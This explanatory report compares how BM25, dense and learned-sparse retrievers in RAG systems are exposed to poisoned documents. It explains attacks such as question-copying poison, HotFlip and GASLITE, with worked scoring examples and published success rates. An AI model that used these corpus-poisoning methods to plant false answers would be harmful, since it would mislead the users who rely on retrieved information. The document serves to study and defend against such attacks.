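# How BM25, dense and graph retrieval differ in their exposure to poisoned documents

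## How poisoned documents reach an AI system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents when a question arrives, and a language model uses them to answer it. The documents can supply information newer than the model's training data and help keep it from making things up, and an organisation can update them without retraining the model. But anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answers. A poisoned passage is text that someone adds to the collection to produce a wrong answer.

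Whether a poisoned passage does any harm depends first on the retriever, which ranks the collection for each question and passes the top results to the language model. BM25 scores a passage by which of the question's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. A dense retriever turns the question and passages into vectors (long lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Graph retrievers follow links, either between documents or between the people, places and things that the documents mention. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested one retriever of each kind against the same attack and concluded that dense and graph retrieval are generally more resistant than BM25. However, in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call it an open question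 whether graph retrieval and related newer designs reduce the opportunities for attack or only move them elsewhere.

### From question to answer

Suppose a harbour museum runs an assistant that answers questions from its archive, and a visitor asks what year the Marrow Bay lighthouse entered service. The archive gives the year as 1871. (The museum, bay and lighthouse are invented.)

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the archive into chunks, because whole documents are too long to rank or read efficiently. Pereira and colleagues used chunks of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and overlapped neighbouring chunks by 64 or 100 tokens so that a fact near a boundary would keep its context. The software then builds an index. For BM25, the index records which words occur in which chunk; for a dense retriever, it holds one vector per chunk; for a graph retriever, it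 also holds the links.

When the question comes in, the retriever scores the chunks against it and passes on the top k. The number k is called the retrieval depth, and many experiments set it at five. The system puts only those top chunks into the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them, so lower-ranked chunks don't affect the model's reply.

Suppose someone adds a page to the archive claiming that the lighthouse entered service in 1884. If the retriever ranks that page eighth, the visitor still gets the answer 1871. If the page ranks second, the model's prompt contains both dates, usually with no information about who wrote which passage.

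### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker here can add documents and knows which questions to target, but cannot change the language model, the retriever or the user's question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot edit or delete genuine documents. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attacker cannot change k, the number of documents retrieved.

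How realistic a poisoning attack is depends on who can write to the collection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) considers systems that take in a wiki, a web crawl or documents from users. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which set the pattern for most of this research, also mentions company insiders and cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attack is less realistic against a closed archive where one careful librarian controls what is added, and *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether any particular deployment grants the access that its experiments assume.

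Studies also differ in how many poisoned documents they let the attacker plant. Zou and colleagues planted five per question. *ToxicRAG* and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allow only one, which is easier to place and harder to notice.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the retriever. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever's parameters nor send it trial questions. A white-box attacker has the parameters, perhaps because the system uses an embedding model that anyone can download, and can calculate how each change in wording would affect a passage's score. *TriShieldRAG* treats white-box access as the upper bound on what an attack can achieve. The distinction matters most for dense retrievers, because BM25's formula is public and an outsider lacks little more than the collection's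 word statistics.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues framed the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the share of target questions that the system answers with the attacker's chosen answer, when the model sees only the passages the retriever returns. A poisoned passage must therefore meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it ranks in the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that it leads the model to the false answer once it is in the prompt, which is tested by checking whether the model gives that answer when it reads the passage alone.

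These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no false answer for the system to repeat. *PoisonedRAG* therefore builds each passage from two parts. One states the false claim in ordinary prose, and the other is meant to make the passage rank high. In the black-box version, the ranking part is the question itself, because no other text would resemble the question more closely. Question-copying poison is text of this kind, in which the expected question or its main words are followed by a false claim. In the white-box version, a search procedure adjusts the words of the ranking part until the passage's vector is close to the question's, which makes the passage embedding-optimised poison.

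The experiments removed each part in turn. On one set of questions, passages with only the question filled all five places in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Passages with only the false claim filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages with both parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time. On another set, passages with only the false claim filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so copying the question gained nothing. How much the copying matters evidently varies with the questions and with the genuine passages that compete for the same places.

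Four public question sets recur in this research:

- Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real, anonymised Google searches, with Wikipedia as the collection. It is the set on which the bare claim filled only half the places.
- HotpotQA, where the bare claim was enough, has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia texts.
- MS MARCO takes its questions from Bing's search logs and its passages from the web.
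- MuSiQue chains two to four simple questions into one, so that each step needs the answer to the step before.

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, planted five poisoned passages per question among millions of genuine ones, and set k to five. The table gives their results for poisoned passages that copy the question, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answered correctly before the attack, using the Contriever retriever.

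| Question set | Genuine passages | Clean accuracy | Attack success, Contriever | Attack success, Contriever-ms | Attack success, ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 83% | 87% |

The study tested three dense retrievers but neither BM25 nor graph retrieval, so its results don't show how the three types of retrieval compare. It does show that dense retrievers can return a poisoned document that copies the user's question. Access to the retriever's internals did not help the attacker much. With Contriever, the white-box version of the attack, which uses that access, succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of questions.

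These rates come from a set-up that favours the attacker, because five planted passages competing for five places leave almost no genuine evidence in the prompt. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint of *PoisonedRAG*, one poisoned passage among five produced the attacker's answer on NQ 48% of the time, two produced it 76% of the time, and five did so every time. Raising k above five also lowered success, because genuine passages filled the extra places, but at k = 50 the attack still worked on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

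The attack's success rate also depends on the language models used. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on NQ with GPT-4o-mini both writing the poison and answering the questions. Success fell from 97% to 62%, though poisoned documents still filled 96% of the retrieved places. When the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the poison, success rose to 84%. The choice of language model thus changed how often retrieved poison altered the answer but barely affected retrieval. This is a good reason to measure the two separately, especially since every model in these tests is now old.

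### Measuring an attack

In the invented museum example, an attacker has chosen ten questions and planted one poisoned passage for each. The system uses k = 5.

| Question | Answer before poisoning | Rank of the poisoned passage | Answer after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | attacker's |
| 2 | correct | 1 | attacker's |
| 3 | correct | 2 | attacker's |
| 4 | correct | 1 | attacker's |
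| 5 | correct | 3 | correct |
| 6 | correct | 2 | model declines |
| 7 | correct | 4 | a different wrong answer |
| 8 | wrong | 1 | a different wrong answer |
| 9 | correct | 9 | correct |
| 10 | model declines | 14 | model declines |

Exposure is the share of attacked questions for which a poisoned passage is among the top k. For the museum, it is eight out of ten, or 80%. Pereira and colleagues call the same quantity Poison@k. Sung and colleagues score each question 1 if the top ten contain at least one passage planted for that question and 0 otherwise, then take the mean. They do not generate answers. Exposure never falls as k increases. At k = 2, the museum's figure would be 60%.

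The average rank of the poison adds some detail, but it can mislead because it depends on how many passages are retrieved. The average is 1.9 across the eight exposed questions, but at k = 2 it would be 1.3 across six. Retrieving more passages makes the average rank look better for the defender while exposing more questions, even though each passage's rank stays the same.

The score margin is the score of the best poisoned passage minus the score of the best genuine one. If the best poisoned passage for question 1 scores 0.82 and the best genuine passage scores 0.74, the margin is +0.08. The margin is negative for question 5, where two genuine passages outrank the poisoned one. Comparing margins is less reliable between retrievers than within one, because a BM25 score has no fixed ceiling and a cosine similarity, the usual dense score, cannot exceed 1.

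In the museum example, clean accuracy is 80%, because the system answered eight of the ten questions correctly before anyone tampered with the archive. A security figure means little without clean accuracy. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that no attacks on BM25 succeeded in a test on NQ, compared with 10% against an undefended dense retriever. But that BM25 set-up found the right document in its top five for only 7% of questions, so it may simply have failed to find the poisoned documents too.

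The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions that the system answers as the attacker wants, but studies differ in what they count as a success. Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer. This rule included a reply that placed the false answer in an alternate universe and then gave the true one. When they checked replies by hand, the rate for GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%. *Architecture Matters* (2026) also requires the correct answer to be absent. *RAGuard* requires the poisoned document to outrank the genuine one and mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues first discarded any question for which the unpoisoned system already gave the attacker's answer, so that they would not count ordinary errors as successes.

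A system can retrieve poisoned passages far more often than it repeats their content in its answers. A thesis on UK building rules, He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, reports that one planted passage per question was enough for the system to retrieve poison every time. Even with five per question, the attacker's value appeared in only 33 of 150 answers (22%).

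Abstention is the model's refusal to answer because it finds the evidence insufficient or unreliable. The museum's abstention rate is 20%, which represents two refusals, one of which would have happened anyway. Refusing is often the right response to contradictory passages, but it can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In the same thesis, every defence that checked the answer against its cited evidence met the target for low attack success by refusing to answer 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and these defences lowered clean accuracy by as much as 74 percentage points.

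The attacker did not choose the other two wrong answers in the table. A study that counted any wrong answer as a success would report 60% for the museum instead of 40%, and one that also counted refusals would report 80%. Some of that increase would not be due to the attack, because the system got question 8 wrong and declined question 10 before any poison was added. In the NQ test by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 82% to 27% under attack, so 73% of the replies were not correct, but only 62% gave the attacker's answer. Before the attack, 18% were already not correct. The thesis by He separates the two counts, using "strict success" for answers that give the attacker's value and "disruption" for any answer that no longer contains the correct value.

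## How BM25 ranks text and why copying the question works

BM25 ranks passages by arithmetic that anyone can check by hand. It grew out of work on probability and search that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others did in the 1970s and 1980s, and the letters stand for "best matching". BM25 treats a passage as an unordered bag of words, looks for the words of the question in it and adds up their contributions. The score of a passage D for a question Q is

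$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q \in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

IDF(q), or inverse document frequency, weights the word q by its rarity. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain q. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in 100 passages has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Rare words such as names and technical terms therefore contribute most of the score.

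The fraction turns f(q,D), the number of times the word occurs in the passage, into a count factor. In a passage of average length, the bracket in the denominator equals 1, so with k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, the factor is 2.2f / (f + 1.2). A word that does not occur adds nothing. One occurrence gives 1.0, two give 1.375, three give 1.571 and ten give 1.964. The factor never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs.

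The bracketed term corrects for length, because a long passage contains more words and would otherwise match more questions by chance. |D| is the passage's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and b sets how strong the correction is. With b at the usual 0.75, a single occurrence gives a factor of 1.26 in a passage half the average length and 0.71 in one twice the average.

### A worked example

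Suppose a visitor to the harbour museum types "Marrow lighthouse service year", and the words have rarity weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1. The genuine passage is "The Marrow light entered service in 1871. The Marrow light left service in 1932." The poisoned passage is "1884 was the year the Marrow lighthouse entered service." In this example, both passages are of average length.

| Word | Rarity weight | Genuine passage | Poisoned passage |
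|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow | 5 | twice: 6.875 | once: 5 |
| lighthouse | 4 | absent: 0 | once: 4 |
| service | 2 | twice: 2.75 | once: 2 |
| year | 1 | absent: 0 | once: 1 |
| Total | | 7 × 1.375 = 9.625 | 12 |

The poisoned passage outranks the genuine one without repeating a word. Covering the question's rare words matters more than repeating words already in the passage. The genuine passage would need to contain "Marrow" and "service" five times each to overtake the poisoned one by repetition alone, which would give it a score of 12.4 (four times each gives only 11.8). A single mention of "lighthouse" would raise its score to 13.6.

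The attacker also doesn't have to copy the whole question. A poisoned passage with only the two rarest words would score 9 and lose, but using each of them twice would raise its score to 12.4, enough to win. However, padding the original poisoned passage to twice the average length would lower its score from 12 to 8.5 and rank it below the genuine one.

### What the attacker has to know

To rank high under BM25, an attacker needs to know the likely wording of the question. Knowing the exact rarity weights would help only a little, since anyone can guess that "Marrow" is rarer than "year".

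Attackers can easily predict some of the wording in a question. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the formula above, relies on BM25 to match exact identifiers such as CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers of known software flaws. A question about a particular flaw may well include its CVE number. The number is rare and has no synonym, so an attacker knows in advance which word BM25 will weight most heavily.

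Sung and colleagues measured how much of the planted documents' effect on BM25 comes from copying the question. They used two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents and 300 questions) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents and 323 questions), and planted five documents per question. Some of these documents contained only the question, while others had more text after it. On SciFact, all five planted documents reached BM25's top ten for every question, even with the added text. Ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1 and higher when relevant documents are near the top, fell from 0.662 to 0.255 with or without the added text. On NFCorpus, the added text changed the score by only 0.004.

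BM25 returned a planted document for only 88% of the NFCorpus questions. Some of the failures probably occurred because the questions are short. They average about 2.5 usable words, so a genuine document can easily contain all of those words and use them more often than the planted document does.

The copied question seems to matter only for getting a poisoned document retrieved, as *GRADA* (2025) concludes. The paper removed the question from Zou and colleagues' poisoned documents and placed the documents directly in the middle of the retrieved set. The documents still produced the attacker's answer for 50% of questions, averaged over three question sets.

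### What defeats a copied question

Paraphrasing the question can defeat copying. If the museum's visitor types "Marrow beacon lit", only "Marrow" counts, because neither passage contains "beacon" or "lit" and BM25 treats "beacon" and "lighthouse" as unrelated words. The genuine passage then wins by 6.875 to 5. But rewording lowers the score of any passage that contains the replaced words, and sometimes that is the genuine one. In the first version of the example, the genuine passage lost because the archive wrote "light" where the visitor wrote "lighthouse".

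Reordering the words of a question makes almost no difference to BM25. *A Study on the Efficiency and Generalization of Light Hybrid Retrievers* (2022) altered questions from NQ and measured BM25's recall, the share of questions with a correct passage among the top 100. Recall was 78.8% for the original questions and 78.3% with the words reordered. Swapping letters, as in a typing error, reduced it to 68.2%. A poisoned passage depends on the same exact word matches, though the study did not test poisoning.

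The other obstacle for an attacker is genuine passages that contain the question's words. An archive is harder to poison if its authors use the same names for things as its visitors do. The attacker can still copy the question twice, which in the example would raise the poisoned passage's score to 16.5. Because the count factor is capped, no amount of copying could take an average-length passage past 26.4.

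### Why text written for embeddings usually fails

BM25 scores a passage by the question's words it contains, not by how close its embedding is to the question's. Poison optimised for embedding similarity therefore scores only if the optimisation happened to leave some of the question's words in it.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised 50 passages against the dense retriever Contriever, each aimed at a group of NQ questions. At least one of these passages reached Contriever's top 20 for 99.4% of held-out test questions. When BM25 searched the same collection, the figure was 0%.

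They also attacked BM25 directly by searching for passages with a high average BM25 score across each group of questions. The search produced passages that repeated a single word, such as "what" fifty times, and these also fooled BM25 on 0% of questions. Different questions share few rare words, so one passage cannot easily score well on many of them. But the result reflects the weakness of the search as much as BM25's resistance. By the formula, the last 49 repetitions of "what" add at most 1.2 times that word's small weight, and a mixture of common question words would have scored higher. An attacker with a better search might therefore fool BM25 on some questions.

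In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted 50 passages in NFCorpus. They used three methods to optimise the passages against the dense retriever GTR-base. HotFlip uses the retriever's internals, Vec2Text reconstructs text from a vector, and the paper's own method, DIGA, favours words that are rare in the collection. The table gives exposure with k = 20.

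| Method | GTR-base | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 2.9% |

Wang and colleagues call DIGA's transfer to BM25 excellent, which overstates a 2.9% result. However, the formula is consistent with their explanation that BM25 finds matches because DIGA's passages tend to contain important words from the questions.

Both experiments made each passage serve many questions, which is the hardest way to attack BM25. Poison aimed at particular questions can do far better. *Confundo* (2026) tuned its poison on three embedding models, then tested it on other retrievers, including BM25. Retrieval rates were nearly perfect on all of them. A likely reason is that a passage about one particular question will name the people and things in that question, whichever retriever it was written for. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that both BM25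 and dense retrievers returned poisoned documents written without access to the system's internals, and that these documents read more naturally than those of earlier attacks. An attack designed for embedding models can therefore also work on BM25 if the finished text contains the question's words.

### Keyword stuffing

Web page owners exploited word matching long before RAG systems existed. They used keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with words people search for, whatever the page is about. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, describe it as a classic way to manipulate earlier search systems and cite accounts from 2005 and 2011.

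BM25 caps how much a page can gain by repeating a word, so repetition earns much less than it would if the ranking simply counted matches. But a page still gets full credit for mentioning each of the question's words once. Web search engines also came to use evidence that a page's owner does not fully control, such as links from other sites. A plain BM25 index of a museum's archive has no such evidence.

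Stuffing also works on some newer retrievers. Tamber and Lin inserted questions at the start of random, unrelated passages and used five dense retrievers to rank them against the MS MARCO collection. One copy of the question brought the passage into the top five in 0–18% of trials, depending on the retriever. Three copies did so in 34–47% of trials, and three copies of only the question's keywords did so in 13–32%.

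They did not attack BM25, but its formula suggests a different pattern. Unrelated text lowers a passage's BM25 score only by making the passage longer, and the first copy of the question raises the score more than any later copy. In a passage of average length, the first copy adds 1.0 to each word's count factor, the second 0.375 and the third 0.196. With four of the five dense retrievers, by contrast, the second copy raised the attack's success rate more than the first did.

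### Learned sparse retrievers

Some retrievers, of which the SPLADE family is the best known, keep BM25's word-by-word matching but let a neural network set the weights. For each text, SPLADE's network assigns a weight to every word in a fixed vocabulary. Most of the weights are zero, which is why the method is called sparse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that SPLADE reuses a language model trained to fill in hidden words, whose outputs already reflect which words are related. A passage that uses the word "automobile" but never "car" can therefore match a question about a car.

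In a later version of SPLADE, the weight of vocabulary word j is

$$w_j=\max_i\,\log\bigl(1+\max(0,z_{ij})\bigr)$$

where z_ij is the network's score for word j at position i in the text. The retriever multiplies each word's weight in the question by its weight in the passage and adds the products. The logarithm holds down large values, much as BM25's count factor does. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) traces the design to BM25 and adds that training penalises words that are active across many documents.

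It is unclear how well SPLADE resists poisoning. Twelve literature searches found no test of it against poisoned passages, though one may exist. *TriShieldRAG* places learned sparse retrievers between BM25 and dense ones, but its threat model assumes a dense retriever.

Copying the question would probably still work, because a passage that does so should activate many of the same words as the question, including words the network adds. On ordinary searches, Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026) found in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* that SPLADE-v3 benefited from extra words a language model had added to the question, provided the original question stayed prominent. This points the same way, since the user's own words evidently still matter a good deal to the ranking.

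Paraphrase would probably protect SPLADE less than it protects BM25, because a poisoned passage about a "beacon" could match a question about a "lighthouse". An attacker could also search for text that exploits the behaviour of SPLADE's neural network, which BM25 doesn't have. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026) examines why the words that SPLADE adds to a text diverge from human intuition. If an attacker could trigger such additions on purpose, a poisoned passage might rank high for a question that it has no visible connection to.

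## How dense retrieval ranks text and where it can be misled

A dense retriever uses neural networks called encoders to turn text into vectors, then compares the vectors instead of the words. This lets it match a question about a "lighthouse" with a passage about a "beacon". The encoders may also help it resist poisoned documents that copy the question, but attackers can exploit the encoders themselves, which BM25 doesn't have.

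### Two encoders and one vector space

One encoder turns the question into a vector and another does the same for each passage, although some retrievers use a single network for both. An encoder first produces a vector for each token, then combines them, often by averaging, into one list of numbers (commonly 768). Retrievers built on large language models usually keep only the last token's vector, because most of these models read from left to right and only the last token can reflect the whole text. A passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, so the software can compute it in advance.

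Retrievers measure similarity in two main ways. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It depends on the lengths of the vectors and on the angle θ between them:

$$q \cdot p = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

Cosine similarity is cos θ alone, so vector length has no effect on it. Suppose the museum's vectors had only two numbers, with the question at (0.8, 0.6), a genuine passage at (0.6, 0.8) and a poisoned passage at (2, 0). The genuine passage scores higher on cosine similarity, 0.96 to 0.80, but the poisoned passage scores higher on the dot product, 1.60 to 0.96, only because its vector is longer.

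Developers arrange this space through contrastive training. They show the encoders a question, a passage that answers it and some passages that don't, then adjust the networks so that the right passage scores higher than the others. A common loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,q\cdot p^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\,q\cdot p^{+}/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot p_j^{-}/\tau}}$$

p⁺ is the passage that answers the question, each p⁻ is one that doesn't, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. With τ at 0.1 and a single wrong passage, similarities of 0.9 for the right passage and 0.7 for the wrong one give a loss of 0.13. If both score 0.9, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the two scores apart.

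Some dense retrievers, such as DPR and ANCE, were trained on questions and answers. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-ms is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO.

### Does training on answers protect against copied questions?

Dense retrieval might resist poison that copies the question, because contrastive training can teach a retriever what answers look like. The museum's genuine passage says that "the Marrow light entered service in 1871". BM25 ranked it below the poisoned passage because it contained neither "lighthouse" nor "year", but a dense retriever could still score it highly. However, the training loss doesn't measure whether a passage is true. A passage that gives the year as 1884 looks as much like an answer as one that gives 1871, so changing only the year in a genuine passage would probably lower its score very little.

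*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests the same planted passages on three dense retrievers, with k = 5 and no defence. It uses five passages for each of 200 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from NQ. Each passage contains its own variant of the question, and the attacker has no access to the retriever. An attack succeeds if the output contains the attacker's answer but not the correct one, and success rates are averaged over three language models.

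| Retriever | Learned from question–passage pairs? | Poisoned passages retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | no | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| ANCE | yes | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| DPR | yes | 42.6% | 61.8% |

Training on answers is not enough to make a retriever as resistant as DPR, since ANCE was also trained on them and did barely better than Contriever. The first column of figures is the share of planted passages retrieved, not exposure, so DPR's 42.6% means that poison still filled about two of the five places in an average prompt. Halving the retrieved poison cut attack success by only about a quarter. Chen and colleagues caution that changing the retriever also changes the genuine passages in the prompt, so the drop in retrieved poison may not explain the whole difference. They give no clean accuracy for the three retrievers either, and DPR may simply be worse at finding relevant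 text of any kind.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) comes close to a cleaner test, which would compare one retriever before and after training on questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif added copies of the question to unrelated toxic statements and planted the resulting passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. Contriever ranked such a passage in its top ten for 96% of questions and first for 59%. For Contriever-ms, the version trained on questions, the figures were 59% and 14%. This training does seem to help, at least when the rest of the poisoned passage is off topic, but it doesn't guarantee protection, since Arctic, another modern retriever, ranked such a passage in its top ten for 90% of questions.

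The protection mostly disappears when the copied question is followed by a false answer. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, such poison worked about as well on Contriever-ms as on Contriever for NQ, and only somewhat less well for MS MARCO, which Contriever-ms was further trained on. A retriever trained to match questions with answers can give a low score to a passage that only repeats the question, but a false answer has the features it was trained to score highly.

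### Biases that favour ordinary-looking poison

A poisoned passage may also benefit from retriever biases unrelated to its claim. Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that neural retrievers tend to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* a preference for short passages and literal matches, even over passages that contained the answer. Attackers usually have a language model write a short passage about a single question, so these biases would help their passages rank higher. The preference for literal matches also means that dense retrievers still rely partly on word matching.

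It is hard to say how much these biases contribute to real attacks. Chen and colleagues included an attack that plants machine-written false passages without copying the question into them. With Contriever on HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85–90% of questions, depending on the language model, compared with 89–91% when the question was copied. On NQ, it succeeded on only 36–40%, compared with 86–92% with the question copied. If machine authorship were enough to get a passage into the top five, the NQ figure should have been much higher. The HotpotQA result may be due more to the passages being about exactly the right subject.

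### Searching for words that move a vector

The weakness particular to dense retrieval is that its similarity score is differentiable, so calculus can show how a small change to the input would affect the score. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, but the encoder represents each token as a vector. The gradient, which measures how small changes to that vector affect the score, gives an estimate of how much the score would rise if another token took its place. The attacker can therefore shortlist promising replacements without running the encoder on every word in the vocabulary. They then run the encoder on the shortlist, keep a replacement that raises the score and move on to another position. This technique, called HotFlip, began as a way to fool text classifiers.

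The same search can aim one passage at many questions. For the dot product, the average similarity between a passage and n questions equals its similarity to their average vector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p=\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Bigr)\cdot p$$

The attacker can therefore aim one passage at a single point between several question vectors, but this works well only if those vectors are close together. When two question vectors are 40 degrees apart, a passage halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with each. At 120 degrees, the similarity falls to 0.50, and genuine passages will usually score higher. Attackers therefore group similar questions and write one passage per group. BM25 has no equivalent midpoint, because it gives a passage no credit for a word that lies between two others in meaning.

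### Attackers who have the model

Zhong and colleagues established the method in 2023, optimising 50-token passages on NQ's training questions. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas repeated the work and wrote a faster version that directly targets the average question vector. It cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The table shows the share of NQ test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

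| Retriever | 10 passages, 2023 | 10 passages, 2025 | 50 passages, 2023 | 50 passages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.1% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 52.5% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 14.7% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 43.4% |
| DPR, trained on several sets | 10.6% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 3.8% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% |

The two studies agree on which retrievers are weak but differ on some numbers. The largest gap on NQ is in the success rate of a single passage against Contriever-ms. The 2023 paper reports 0.5%, but a rerun of its code gave 48.4%, and Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original figure. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues misled all of these retrievers on at least half of the questions.

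The passages also worked on collections they were not written for. Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on NQ questions reached the top 20 for 94% of finance questions and 70% of the queries in ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments.

These are retrieval rates, and most of the retrieved text was gibberish. It could push genuine passages out of the prompt, but it contained no claim for the language model to repeat. When Chen and colleagues ran this attack on undefended systems using Contriever, the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 0–8% of questions. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan and optimising only the rest. This reduced the retrieval rate on Contriever from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten.

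Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger attack, GASLITE, which keeps the attacker's statement intact and optimises the text after it. The earlier method chose tokens, but an attacker can plant only text, and the retriever may split that text into different tokens. GASLITE corrects this flaw. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it against nine retrievers on MS MARCO under three assumptions about what the attacker knows.

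| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | first place for every question on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with half of its questions as a sample | 10 | top ten for over half of the unseen questions on six of nine retrievers |
| A sample of questions on all subjects | 100 | top ten for 5–20% of unseen questions on most retrievers |

The second assumption is the most worrying for a real system, because an attacker who wants to spread a falsehood about one person or product can easily guess what people will ask. In a small trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves with the embedding model MiniLM. They added ten passages disparaging Harry, which they had optimised on web search questions. At least one of these passages reached the top three for 65% of 20 new questions,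 and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. Without optimisation, the same text reached the top three for 5% of the questions and turned no answers negative.

An attacker who has the model may not need sample questions. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts from a genuine document that already ranks first, changes its vectors directly instead of searching over words, and uses a second network to turn the result back into text. The new document has almost the same vector as the original but reads as nonsense. Against the retriever SimLM on NQ, such documents reached the top ten for 49% of questions and the top 50 for 70%. A version of HotFlip aimed at the same documents reached 77% and 82%, but it took almost ten minutes per document instead of two, and its text was much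 easier for a filter to spot. As with the 2023 attack, the aim was to fill the results with useless text, so these figures don't show how often the method could plant a false answer.

### Newer retrievers and the limits of their resistance

Most of the retrievers above are small by today's standards. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the faster HotFlip attack against six retrievers built on large language models and two older-style encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3. They planted 50 passages and measured the share of unseen questions for which at least one of those passages ranked in the top 20.

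| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models are harder to attack in this way, and results on Contriever, the retriever that poisoning studies use most, are a poor predictor of how vulnerable other retrievers are. Larger models within a family also seem more resistant. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25% of questions against the smallest Qwen3 model and on 11% against the largest.

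However, this resistance applies to attacks on broad groups of questions. When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed GASLITE at single known questions, its passages reached the top ten every time against the smallest Qwen3 model too. GTE's perfect record is also hard to interpret because its developers have not published the details of its training. Li and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model one of GTE's unusual features, attention that runs in both directions, but the model did not consistently cope better with reworded questions.

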